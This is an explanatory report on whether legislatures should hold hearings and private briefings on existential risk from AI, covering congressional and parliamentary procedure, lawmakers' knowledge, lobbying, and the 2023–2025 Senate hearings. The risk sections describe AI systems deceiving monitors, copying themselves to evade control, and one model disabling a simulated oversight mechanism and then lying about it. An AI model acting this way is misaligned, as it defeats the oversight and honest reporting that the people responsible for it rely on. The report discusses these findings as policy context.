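# Should legislatures hold hearings and private briefings on existential risk from AI?

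## What is being proposed, and how do hearings and briefings work?

Existential risk from AI is the risk that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and the heads of several AI companies have warned the public about it. One proposed response is for legislatures to hold hearings and private briefings on the risk. An early written version of this proposal is point eight of *AI Policy Proposals*, a list of fifteen measures from the Existential Risk Observatory, an Amsterdam group. It was published in November 2023, the month Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit.

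In point eight, the Observatory calls on governments to acknowledge officially that developing frontier AI carries a risk of human extinction, and to tell their citizens so. It also calls for parliamentary hearings with the chief executives of AI companies and leading academics, and for private briefings for politicians and other policymakers. Frontier AI here means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. People in the field call the companies that train these models labs, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

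This is a modest request compared with the others on the list. The Observatory also calls for a halt to training models larger than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, a ban on research that seems likely to make frontier models more capable, and referendums on whether anyone should build superintelligence. A committee can hold a hearing without agreeing to any of these, which is probably much of the idea's appeal.

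Two points on the Observatory's list are in tension, though. In point seven, the Observatory complains that there is "no academic consensus yet" on whether the risk exists. In point eight, it wants to establish "a ground truth of AI risks" and cites 262 AI scientists who agree that human-level AI poses an extinction risk. Both can be true, since 262 people can agree on something their field has not settled, but they call for different kinds of session. A private briefing works well for passing on a settled answer. If the question is still open, legislators need to hear and question people who disagree with each other, which is closer to what a hearing is for.

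The Observatory's own measurements put awareness of the risk among the American public at around 15%. Barten, the group's director, sees this as a major reason why bills such as SB-1047, a Californian bill on frontier AI safety, fail: "Why solve a problem one does not see in the first place?" SB-1047 is an awkward example, because California's legislators passed it in 2024 and the governor vetoed it.

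### What the risk is

Existential risk includes both human extinction and futures in which people survive but permanently lose most of what they could have become. Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* criticises the dominant school of researchers on this subject for defining existential risk by the loss of very large quantities of value rather than by extinction. A witness may use the term in the wider sense while legislators take it to mean only extinction, which could cause confusion. Catastrophic risk is broader still and includes very large harms that need not threaten humanity's survival, such as a mass-casualty attack made with AI help.

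Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks. The Observatory uses a weaker definition, "significantly more capable than humans at a wide range of cognitive tasks". An AI could meet that definition and still be worse than people at many other things.

Most of the argument about extinction concerns loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines this as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, an AI would need the ability to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving the people who monitor it or copying itself to other computers, and a tendency to use that ability. Someone would also have to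 deploy it where it had the access and permissions to do great damage, such as in a power grid or in the cloud computing that other systems run on.

The tendency is the part newcomers find strange, because nobody sets out to build a machine that works against its makers. It could arise, for instance, if training instils a different goal from the one the developers intended. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Collecting the coin and going to that spot had required the same behaviour during training, so the researchers could not tell from good results which goal the agent had learned. In another experiment, researchers told a model to reach a goal "at all costs", and it disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made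 false statements about what it had done.

People could also lose control of AI by gradually handing over decisions to it until they can no longer take them back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both this passive loss of control and AI systems that actively undermine control.

The second main route is misuse, in which a person directs the AI to do harm. The worry is mostly about cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because the companies' tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Most attacks of this kind would be catastrophic but not existential, though the line is hard to draw for an engineered pandemic.

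Experts disagree about how likely these risks are, so the answer legislators get will depend on whom they ask. Some experts think extinction through loss of control is plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Two reviews from 2026 also differ in emphasis. The Singapore document, published in August, points to early signs that highly autonomous, goal-directed systems are an imminent concern. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), published in October, found loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible, but still recommended that regulators keep monitoring the abilities that would make them possible.

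### The extinction statement

The best-known evidence that the worry is serious is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories declare that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; the chief executives of the three best-known labs, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic; and one sitting member of the US Congress, Ted Lieu. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its staff confirmed signatures by email or in person, and no leaders of Meta, another large AI developer, had signed.

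The sentence contains no probability, date, policy, or explanation of how extinction would happen. The Center deliberately kept it short because it wanted experts to find out how many of their colleagues shared the concern. A legislator can therefore learn from it who holds this view, but not why they hold it.

Some signatories have gone further elsewhere. Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, a campaigner's paper written for the 2023 summit, cites Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Miotti argues that the danger comes from "scaling", the building of ever larger, more autonomous and more opaque systems, which only a few companies do and which the vast majority of applied AI research, such as cancer detection, does not involve. If that is right, the list of people a committee most needs to question is short.

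### How a congressional hearing works

The Observatory addresses much of its list to governments, but legislative committees normally call hearings. A committee chair can bring a chief executive before the committee without the support of a minister or president, who cannot do so even if they accept all of point eight.

In the United States, the process starts with the committee chair. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a set of guides by Congress's nonpartisan research staff, describes the usual steps. Committee staff write the chair a memo on the need for the hearing, its scope, possible witnesses, political considerations and the expected outcome, which may be a bill or only the hearing itself. If the chair approves, staff book a room and notify the committee's members at least a week ahead. House committees have similar freedom and can hold hearings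 even when the House is in recess, according to the service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025).

Witnesses can testify only if invited. Committee staff look for candidates and often interview them before the chair sends a formal letter. Committees generally try for a range of views, but no rule requires it, and a committee may invite only people who agree with each other. In both the House and the Senate, minority party members can insist on calling their own witnesses on at least one day of hearings. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Senate minority seldom invokes this right formally because the parties usually agree on the witness list. Committees sometimes include celebrity witnesses to attract the press, and the head of a famous AI company serves that purpose well.

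Witnesses before most Senate committees submit written testimony at least a day ahead and then summarise it aloud. Senators take turns asking questions, which staff often draft, either alternating between the parties by seniority or going in order of arrival. Some committees limit each senator to five minutes per witness until everyone present has had a turn, which leaves very little time to follow up an evasive answer about how a lab tests its models. Most Senate committees need only one member present to take testimony, so a hearing may inform only one senator, some staff and anyone watching the video. House committees need at least two members present.

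Senators often send witnesses written questions after a hearing, and the replies are sometimes more useful than the answers given in person. The committee can print the replies with the testimony in the published record. Senate committees must post a transcript or recording of an open hearing within 21 business days.

Most Senate committees rarely put witnesses under oath at hearings on legislation and use the oath mainly for investigations and confirmations. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) points out that the criminal ban on false statements to federal authorities also covers committee investigations, so witnesses in those investigations can be prosecuted for lying even if they are not under oath.

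If someone declines an invitation, a committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to appear or hand over documents. Most House committee chairs can issue one on their own authority, usually after telling the senior minority member. In the Senate, only the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its investigations subcommittee let the chair do so without that member's consent. For hearings on AI risk, documents may be more useful than testimony, because a lab's internal test results show things that a well-prepared chief executive will leave out.

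A committee can subpoena evidence only on matters within its remit. In *United States v. Rumely* (1953), the Supreme Court sided with a bookseller's secretary who had refused a committee's demands, because the committee's charter covered lobbying of Congress and the witness had tried only to sway the public. A committee that wants a lab's files on extinction risk would have to tie the demand to a subject its chamber has assigned to it. Enforcement is also slow. A chamber can refer someone who defies a subpoena for prosecution, but the Justice Department decides whether to bring the case. A conviction carries up to a year in prison but does not necessarily produce the documents. A civil suit is more likely to produce them. House rules also describe subpoenas as reaching people and organisations within the United States.

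Some sessions look like hearings but lack most of these powers. In 2026 Republicans on the House Oversight Committee began to replace hearings with "roundtables", including one on AI and American power on 16 April. House Oversight Democrats' *Republicans' Loss of Operational Control of the Oversight Committee* (2026), a staff memo, complains that roundtables have no oath, no guaranteed minority witnesses and no chance to move for a subpoena. The memo is partisan, but a Republican subcommittee chair, Glenn Grothman, publicly gave much the same explanation for the change, saying that members of both parties had been using hearings to make motions on unrelated topics. Although the dispute was about the Epstein investigation rather than AI, the AI session still lost its formal powers.

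### How a British inquiry works

In Britain, the usual method is an inquiry, in which a select committee investigates a topic and produces a report. A British select committee is permanent and scrutinises a department or subject, whereas in the US the term usually means a temporary committee set up for one subject. Its members come from several parties, and in the Commons other MPs elect the chair, according to UK Parliament's *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence*. The committee chooses its own topic and then invites written evidence from anyone, whereas in Congress the invitation comes first. A sceptical academic or a small campaign group can therefore submit an argument to a British committee without knowing anybody.

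The committee hears from only a few of those who write in. It questions witnesses in panels, usually in public, and Parliament normally broadcasts the sessions and publishes a transcript. Staff prepare a background paper with suggested questions. UK Parliament advises MPs to use their questions to draw out evidence rather than to make speeches, since they can put their own views in the report. The University of Lincoln's *Engaging with Parliament* (2021) explains that the responsible minister often appears last, after the committee has heard other witnesses' views on the government's policy. The members then try to agree on a report across party lines, and the government has two months to reply to its recommendations.

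American hearings have no equivalent of this reply. Ministers can reject every recommendation, but they have to do it in writing and give reasons that others can challenge. However, a parliament outside the United States cannot easily compel American executives to attend. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but a foreign committee that wants to hear from OpenAI or Anthropic depends largely on their goodwill.

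### How briefings differ

A private briefing informs legislators or their staff without leaving a public record. Anyone who can get a meeting can give one, including government agencies, labs, academics and campaigners. Congress can also pass laws requiring officials to brief it. Briefings get less notice than hearings but happen far more often. The Congressional Research Service calls such informal contacts, together with voluntary answers to document requests, the "unseen but predominant components of congressional investigations".

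In a private briefing, a politician can ask a basic question without looking foolish on television, and a company can discuss a weakness it would never describe in public. But a briefing has no minority witness, no transcript and usually nobody there to object. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, a campaign group's guide based on its own meetings, advises colleagues to lead with the 2023 statement, because a legislator who hears only that AI could cause extinction will ask "How so?" and the advocate will have to prove it. This is sound advice on persuasion, but it steers the legislator away from asking how AI could cause extinction, which is the question that most needs an answer.

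A classified briefing is restricted to people cleared for secret information. It suits material such as intelligence on foreign AI programmes or details of how a model might help someone make a weapon. But legislators cannot repeat what they heard, so they may struggle to explain a vote based on it.

Point eight leaves out two formal options between the open hearing and the private briefing. A Senate committee can vote to close a hearing for reasons listed in the Senate's rules, and it still keeps a transcript unless a majority decides otherwise. Many committees can also take depositions, where committee lawyers question a witness in private, usually under oath and with a transcript. The Oversight Manual suggests that witnesses may be more candid in a deposition than in public. That combination of privacy and legal weight could suit a lab employee who knows about a safety problem better than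 either of the Observatory's two formats.

### What a session can lead to

People who call a hearing or a briefing a success often leave out what it succeeded at. The possible results form a rough ladder:

1. Attention: journalists cover the subject, and other legislators notice it.
2. Knowledge: legislators understand something they did not understand before. Only a test or a careful interview can show this, and a good question at a hearing may be the work of staff.
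3. Public positions: legislators commit themselves by name, in a speech or a signed statement. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, for example, counts 125 parliamentarians who signed that group's statement in Britain.
4. Disclosures by companies: a lab reveals test results, plans or incidents that it had kept to itself.
5. Bills: someone drafts and introduces legislation.
6. Laws: the legislature passes it, and it takes effect.
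7. Changed company conduct: labs train, test or release their models differently.

Only the last rung directly makes anyone safer, and a session can reach it without the two below, as when a lab changes a policy in the week before its chief executive has to defend it. The higher the rung, the harder it also is to attribute the result to the session, since a law has many causes. Even a bill that appears a month after a hearing may not have resulted from it, because Senate staff list "preparation of legislation" among the expected outcomes before the chair has approved the hearing, and sometimes the hearing is held because of the bill.

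## What do legislators know about frontier AI, and who teaches them?

Judging whether a hearing or briefing taught legislators anything requires knowing what they understood beforehand. The fullest account comes from a campaigner, a policy adviser at ControlAI who briefed more than 70 parliamentarians at Westminster and in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. In its guide to those meetings, ControlAI estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, which mostly meant they had occasionally used a chatbot for a simple task, such as help with a speech. One staff member thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes".

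Their offices could not fill the gaps in their knowledge. MPs typically had three to five staff, many of whom spent most of their time on constituents' problems. Members of the devolved legislatures had two to four, and some peers had none. Most staff said they wanted to learn more about AI but often lacked the time. Parliament also does little to prepare its members for the job in general. In YouGov's *Civic Future MP polling* (2025), fewer than a third of the 108 MPs surveyed thought that new MPs get enough training.

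By February 2026 the same adviser had given 140 introductory briefings. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2026) recalls that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer programs an AI system to deceive its users or resist being shut down. The update also quotes an American advocate who had similar experiences in Washington, where at least five congressional offices, some belonging to members of the Judiciary Committee, did not know that existing whistleblower laws leave out AI developers. One House member did not know that people cannot simply look inside a language model and read how it works.

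These are campaigners' impressions. Nobody tested the parliamentarians' knowledge, "somewhat familiar" could mean many things, and ControlAI has an interest in finding that legislators need briefings. Those who accepted a meeting may also differ from those who ignored the email. They could be more curious about AI than their colleagues, in which case parliamentarians as a whole know less than these impressions suggest, or they could have accepted because they knew so little.

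### What surveys add

YouGov also polled MPs about AI in June 2023 for Appraise, a policy network. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reported that 23% felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society. Only 6% thought that existing regulators had the skills to handle AI, according to UK Tech News' *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023). The poll measured how well MPs felt they understood AI, not how well they actually did, and Britain has since elected a new House of Commons.

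More recent surveys mostly cover AI use and opinions. In a March 2026 poll of Ohio's legislature, most of the 40 members who responded said they used AI in their legislative work, but 38% were undecided about whether the government should use it more, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026). HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reports that 57% of congressional aides in another poll wanted a mix of federal and state regulation, but this doesn't show how much the aides understood. There is little research on policymakers' views on AI in general. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) identified only one earlier study of American policymakers' views, a survey of 690 local officials.

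Zambia's National Assembly took a more sensible approach and surveyed all of its MPs and staff before designing any training. It found uneven knowledge and significant gaps on AI governance, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the global organisation of parliaments. But none of these surveys checked whether a legislator could explain, say, how a lab tests a model for dangerous abilities. A ten-question quiz before and after a briefing would be easy to run, though few senators would probably agree to take it.

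### Does using AI help?

Some senior members of Congress have never tried AI. *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) reports that more than two dozen members of Congress and governors said they had rarely or never used it. Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, answered "Heavens no" when asked about using AI. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, said she needed a primer on the subject. One exception is Don Beyer, a 76-year-old congressman who went back to university for a master's degree in machine learning.

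Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that handles much of technology policy, doesn't think he has ever used AI and doesn't see why he should. "You don't need to do drugs like heroin to know they should be regulated," he said in a statement. This is a fair point about whether to regulate AI, but a weaker one about how to regulate it. Doctors can tell Congress what heroin does, and its effects hardly change from year to year. But AI changes so quickly that a legislator who last tried a chatbot in 2024 will picture something much weaker than the systems Congress is now debating.

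Regular users have a version of this problem too. McDaniel (2026) reports in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that Senate offices may use chatbots like ChatGPT but not the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate on AI safety. Everyday use also probably teaches very little about existential risk, because a senator cannot tell from a well-drafted speech whether the model that wrote it would disable its own oversight in a test.

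Legislators now also learn from chatbots. Congressional staff use them to write speeches, draft amendments and prepare questions for hearings, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). One aide pasted a chatbot's answer, including its time stamp, into the public record of a defence bill. AI labs' products may therefore help write the questions that committees ask those labs. The Congressional Research Service has been more cautious. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reported that when the service's staff tried AI on bill summaries, less than 3% of the results met their standards. The service hopes a specialised model would do better.

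### Science offices

A legislature can also employ its own experts. The usual American example is the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress created in 1972 and closed in 1995. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes how it worked. A committee chair requested a study, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved it. Some requests needed only a quick response, while others led to analyses costing hundreds of thousands of dollars. The committee received the full report, and every member of Congress could read a summary. The office produced about 750 reports in 23 years.

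Newt Gingrich and the Republicans abolished the Office of Technology Assessment in a push for smaller government. It cost $22 million a year then, or about $45 million in today's money. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, is among those who want Congress to rebuild it. Zach Graves, who argued for this in 2018 with Kevin Kosar, now a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, thinks an equivalent today would cost closer to $100 million, which is tiny next to the federal budget. Kosar attributes the lack of progress to voters already thinking Congress has too many staff, so few politicians want to argue for hiring more.

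Congress funds two surviving bodies that do some of the same work. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending and programmes, set up a science and technology team that has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kosar calls it "better than nothing". The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions and writes reports for them. In June 2026 its director told a House panel that $1.6 million would help it hire staff who focus on AI and obtain that specialised model. *State of the Congress 2024* (2024), the Congressional Management Foundation's survey of senior congressional staff, found signs that access to good nonpartisan expertise had improved between 2022 and 2023, though the question was about policy in general and not AI.

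In Britain, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) writes short briefings for both Houses, and outside experts review them before publication. The European Parliament's equivalent, STOA, is a panel of its own members that commissions longer studies, often from outside researchers. Both get their budgets from their parliaments, not from companies or campaign groups. Germany's parliament also kept its technology assessment office, which published a study of generative AI six months after the launch of ChatGPT.

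These offices write about catastrophic risk partly in response to what legislators want to know. They cover all of science and technology, so they have to divide their time between AI, energy, medicine and many other subjects. The OTA studied what committees asked it to study, and the GAO and the Congressional Research Service still do much of their work at Congress's request. A committee whose members have never heard of loss of control is unlikely to ask for a report on it. This is a reason for somebody else to give the first briefing, even in a legislature with an excellent science office.

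### Fellowships

Fellowships are quicker to set up than a new office, and they put experts alongside staff as they draft bills. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places people with expertise in emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, instead trains people who already work in Congress or the administration. Its AI policy director, Samuel Hammond, says staff come to him with no instructions except that their boss "wants to do something on AI".

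Transformer reports complaints that these fellowships too often have links to the tech industry. Critics also object to their links to people who worry about existential risk. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying through Horizon for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that this would draw Congress towards speculative dangers and away from harms that AI was already causing. Some also pointed to Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, so the two complaints overlap.

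Neither complaint shows that a particular fellow changed a particular bill. But a funder can influence Congress by choosing which kind of expert to send, even if the fellows it pays give honest advice. An office that takes a fellow with a background in AI safety will probably hear more about catastrophic risk than one that takes a copyright specialist. Kosar thinks the schemes do good on the whole, especially when fellows stay on in government, but asks why Congress relies on outsiders for "brain power" when it could hire these people itself.

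### Courses

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) runs an annual course for congressional staff. *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (Stanford HAI, 2026) lists fifteen sessions over three days in August 2026, on subjects such as data, chips, healthcare, robotics, schools, energy and national security. One hour-long session was on "Mitigating Risk: Implementing Safe and Robust AI" and another was on AI agents. No session title mentioned extinction, catastrophe or loss of control, although speakers may have raised these subjects, and the national security session seems a likely place for that. A staffer who attended all three days would have learned about many aspects of AI, but the risk described in the 2023 extinction statement would have been at most a small part of the course.

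The guest list also favoured industry. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, spoke at a keynote dinner about "The New American Industrial Era". John Hennessy, the chair of Google's parent company, Alphabet, took part in the closing talk. Hammond points out that Nvidia has plenty of chip experts but also a clear commercial interest in the rules on chip sales. Universities have interests too, and the organisers told staff in their welcome note that American leadership in AI requires sustained investment in academic research.

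Other courses are available. MIT invited congressional staff to a seminar on AI in February 2026 (House Committee on Ethics, 2026). The POPVOX Foundation, a non-profit, trains staff to use language models in their work, according to the Washington Examiner. This may save an overworked office time, but it is a different subject from what frontier AI could do to the world.

### Government reports and institutes

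The International AI Safety Report, the review by Bengio and colleagues, is the most thorough treatment of catastrophic risk that a legislator can get without asking anybody. It explains misuse and loss of control, and describes the evidence and the disagreements among experts. The British government provides its secretariat. But the report is long, and the staff who would need to read it told ControlAI they had no time.

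Politicians sometimes use the International AI Safety Report. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, cited that year's edition when he warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" and not only from the people using them. But Kyle ran the department that helped produce the report. Backbenchers are more likely to hear about it from a campaigner, and ControlAI's guide recommends citing it in meetings.

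Britain's AI Security Institute has direct experience of testing frontier models, which the other teachers mostly lack. A minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in March 2026 that the government had set it up "to deepen our understanding of frontier AI risks" (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The government funds it and has exempted it from the usual limits on civil service pay so that it can compete with companies for staff. However, the institute works for ministers. MPs can read what it publishes, question ministers about it or call its staff as witnesses, but they cannot direct its research as a congressional committee could direct the OTA's. Narayan also said that the institute has a part in making sure that AI delivers growth, which might sometimes conflict with telling Parliament that a model is dangerous.

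There is little evidence on whether any of this teaching works. Descriptions of it give the number of reports the OTA produced, the size of the GAO team's staff and where fellowships place people. None of this measures whether legislators understood AI better or made different decisions. A fellowship programme could find out more by comparing offices that got a fellow with similar offices that applied but didn't get one. Researchers have already run experiments on informing lawmakers about other subjects.

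### Lobbying as a source of information

When legislators have no advisers of their own to ask about AI, companies brief them instead. Transformer reports that this happens in Congress, and that the briefings' message fits the sponsoring company's interests. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million on lobbying in 2025, nearly four times what the Congressional Research Service wanted for AI staff and its specialised model. Google spent $16.5 million and Meta $26 million, though only part of that concerned AI.

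In the same assessment that counted ControlAI's signatories, lgonza (2026) and a co-author went through British government disclosures for October 2024 to December 2025. They found at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the AI industry or groups that favour AI. Of these, 314, or about five a week, were at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy. They put the ratio of industry to non-industry voices in that department's AI meetings at 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while all the non-industry voices together had 28.

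The two authors are hardly neutral. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and whose founders include some ControlAI staff. They conclude that ControlAI deserves more funding, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on their draft. They disclose all of this. Their figures are also a little puzzling, because if there were 28 non-industry voices, a ratio of 8.7 to 1 implies about 244 industry ones, which is fewer than the 314 meetings. Presumably they counted voices and meetings differently.

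The general picture is still believable, because others have found something similar. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* counted 90 meetings between ministers and five big technology companies in the second half of 2024. According to Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister “too cosy” with Google and Amazon* (2025), Kyle alone had 15 meetings with seven large technology and AI firms in the first three months of 2025, up from ten in the previous quarter. Baroness Jones, a minister in the Lords, called the claim that the government listens only to big tech "as unfair as it is unfounded".

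AI may not be a special case. Spotlight on Corruption's *Levelling the playing field* (2025) found that two banks, HSBC and Barclays, met Treasury ministers more often than all civil society, consumer and public interest groups combined. This resembles the gap between Google and everyone else at the technology department, and it suggests that large companies routinely get this kind of access in British government.

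The numbers are also weak evidence of what ministers learned. The department, often called DSIT, publishes a list of its ministers' meetings every quarter, usually with a short phrase for the purpose of each. One entry from April 2025 lists Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business alongside the energy regulator, a public research agency and Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, for a first meeting about AI and energy, where extinction may never have come up. Nor do people from industry necessarily play down the risk, since the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement.

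The bigger problem with the comparison to ControlAI is that these meetings were with ministers. ControlAI mostly briefs backbench MPs and peers, who vote on laws and sit on committees but do not run departments. It had about one documented meeting with a minister in the whole period, and more than 160 with parliamentarians by May 2026. Setting 530 beside either number compares access to two different groups, as the two authors point out. They add that meeting companies is part of a minister's job and is not in itself evidence of undue influence.

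Nobody can work out the same ratio for Parliament, because MPs do not have to disclose whom they meet. The nearest thing to evidence again comes from ControlAI. Several people it briefed, especially MPs and their staff, said that technology firms often lobbied them about the benefits of AI, and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

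## What have public hearings in the US Congress achieved?

Anyone can watch or read Congress's public hearings on AI, whereas lobbyists' meetings leave no transcript. The hearings that dealt with extinction or loss of control began in 2023, and Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, took part in most of them.

### May 2023: Altman, Marcus and Montgomery

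On 16 May 2023, Blumenthal's Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies. Hawley was the subcommittee's senior Republican. The one-sentence extinction statement was published two weeks later.

Extinction came up only briefly. Blumenthal quoted an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman talked about jobs in his reply. Marcus later told the senators that Altman still hadn't said what his worst fear was, and that they ought to find out. Altman then said he feared that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", which could happen in many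 ways, but he didn't describe any. "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," he said. Two weeks later he signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. One more follow-up question might have got that concern on the record at the hearing.

The witnesses made more specific proposals. Altman asked for a new agency to license models above a certain level of ability, for tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and for independent audits. Marcus wanted an international body and a safety review before release, like the one for new drugs. Montgomery preferred to build on existing regulators and write rules for particular uses of AI. Journalists covered the hearing heavily, in large part because it was so unusual for a chief executive to ask Congress for regulation.

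### July 2023: Amodei, Bengio and Russell

On 25 July the same subcommittee heard Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. This time Blumenthal mentioned extinction in his opening statement. Russell warned in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), machines that match or exceed people in every relevant way, would bring "potential catastrophic risks to humanity, up to and including human extinction", because nobody yet knows how to control such machines.

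Russell also explained how a machine might acquire a goal that nobody gave it. A language model learns to imitate human writing. People write with goals, such as selling a product or winning an argument, so a model that imitates them well may pick up similar goals. Developers can't check, because they don't understand how the trained model works inside. Russell's example was a chatbot in Microsoft's search engine that declared its love for a New York Times journalist and went on for pages about why he should leave his wife. Russell was answering the "How so?" question that campaigners try to avoid in their briefings, in terms a senator could follow without technical training.

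Amodei concentrated on misuse. Anthropic had found that AI tools could already fill in some of the steps in making a biological weapon that are missing from textbooks and Google. He expected a substantial risk within two to three years that AI could fill in all of them. He said that Anthropic had briefed government officials on these results, and that all of them found the results disquieting. The disclosure was substantive, though Anthropic chose what to include. The forecast has partly held up. The labs that added safeguards in 2025 couldn't rule out that their models could give this kind of help, but they hadn't shown that the models could.

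Bengio told the senators that human-level AI could be a few years or a few decades away. Senator Blumenthal then summed up the witnesses as agreeing that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away". Bengio repeated that there was a lot of uncertainty and that it could take a couple of decades. Blumenthal had taken in the warning but left out the uncertainty, and he learned this only because Bengio was still there to correct him.

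The three witnesses' requests overlapped considerably. Amodei wanted new models to pass safety tests before release, including tests by outsiders, and wanted Congress to fund research on how to measure the risks. Bengio wanted licences, independent audits and research into defences against a rogue AI. He guessed that good regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps a hundred times less likely. Russell wanted unsafe systems to be subject to recall from the market. He argued that no government agency could match the industry's spending on AI, but that a company would have a strong reason to understand its own product if a recall could put it out of business. He also asked for a kill switch that must be used if a system breaks into other computers or copies itself.

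Participants spent some of the remaining time discussing where computer chips come from and how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect the supply. Hawley said the real question was whether Congress would "actually do anything".

### From the hearings to a bill

In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for an AI law, in which an independent body would license companies that develop powerful general-purpose models. Licensing is the easiest policy position in Congress to trace back to a hearing. Altman asked for it at a hearing in May, and in July Blumenthal put it first on a list of standards that he said built on that hearing and were gaining support from both parties. Both senators had long criticized big technology companies and would probably have wanted some kind of AI law anyway, but they seem to have got the idea of licensing from the witnesses.

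It then took them two more years to introduce a bill on testing frontier AI, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) of September 2025. Under the bill, the Department of Energy would run a programme to test advanced AI and assess the risk of "adverse AI incidents", including loss of control, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). By then Altman, the best-known witness to have supported requiring government approval for models, had turned against the idea.

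The Biden administration met some of the witnesses' requests sooner. Amodei had suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology do the work on measurement, and by November 2023 the administration had announced an AI Safety Institute there. The July hearing was at most a small part of the reason, because the announcement came in the same week as Britain's AI Safety Summit and days after a long executive order on AI, and officials had been working on both for months. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the institute still exists under another name.

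### The hearings of 2024 and 2025

In September 2024 the Judiciary subcommittee heard from people who had left AI companies. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that human-level AI could at worst lead to human extinction. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, testified that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have got around the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models. No chief executive has volunteered anything comparable at a hearing. In May 2025 Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the full committee, introduced a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. The testimony may have helped prompt the bill, but OpenAI's restrictive exit agreements had caused a scandal in the press four months before the hearing.

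Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025, having kept the House, and most AI hearings that year were about subjects other than existential risk. In September the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2025) examined the Trump administration's plan for AI, and the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025) covered the future of AI in general. Hawley, who now chaired the Judiciary Committee's crime subcommittee, held a hearing on chatbots that harm children. *AI Hearings* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, records that Blumenthal used that hearing to call for testing before release. Amodei had asked for such testing in 2023 because of biological weapons, so a measure against catastrophic risk was now getting attention because of harm to children.

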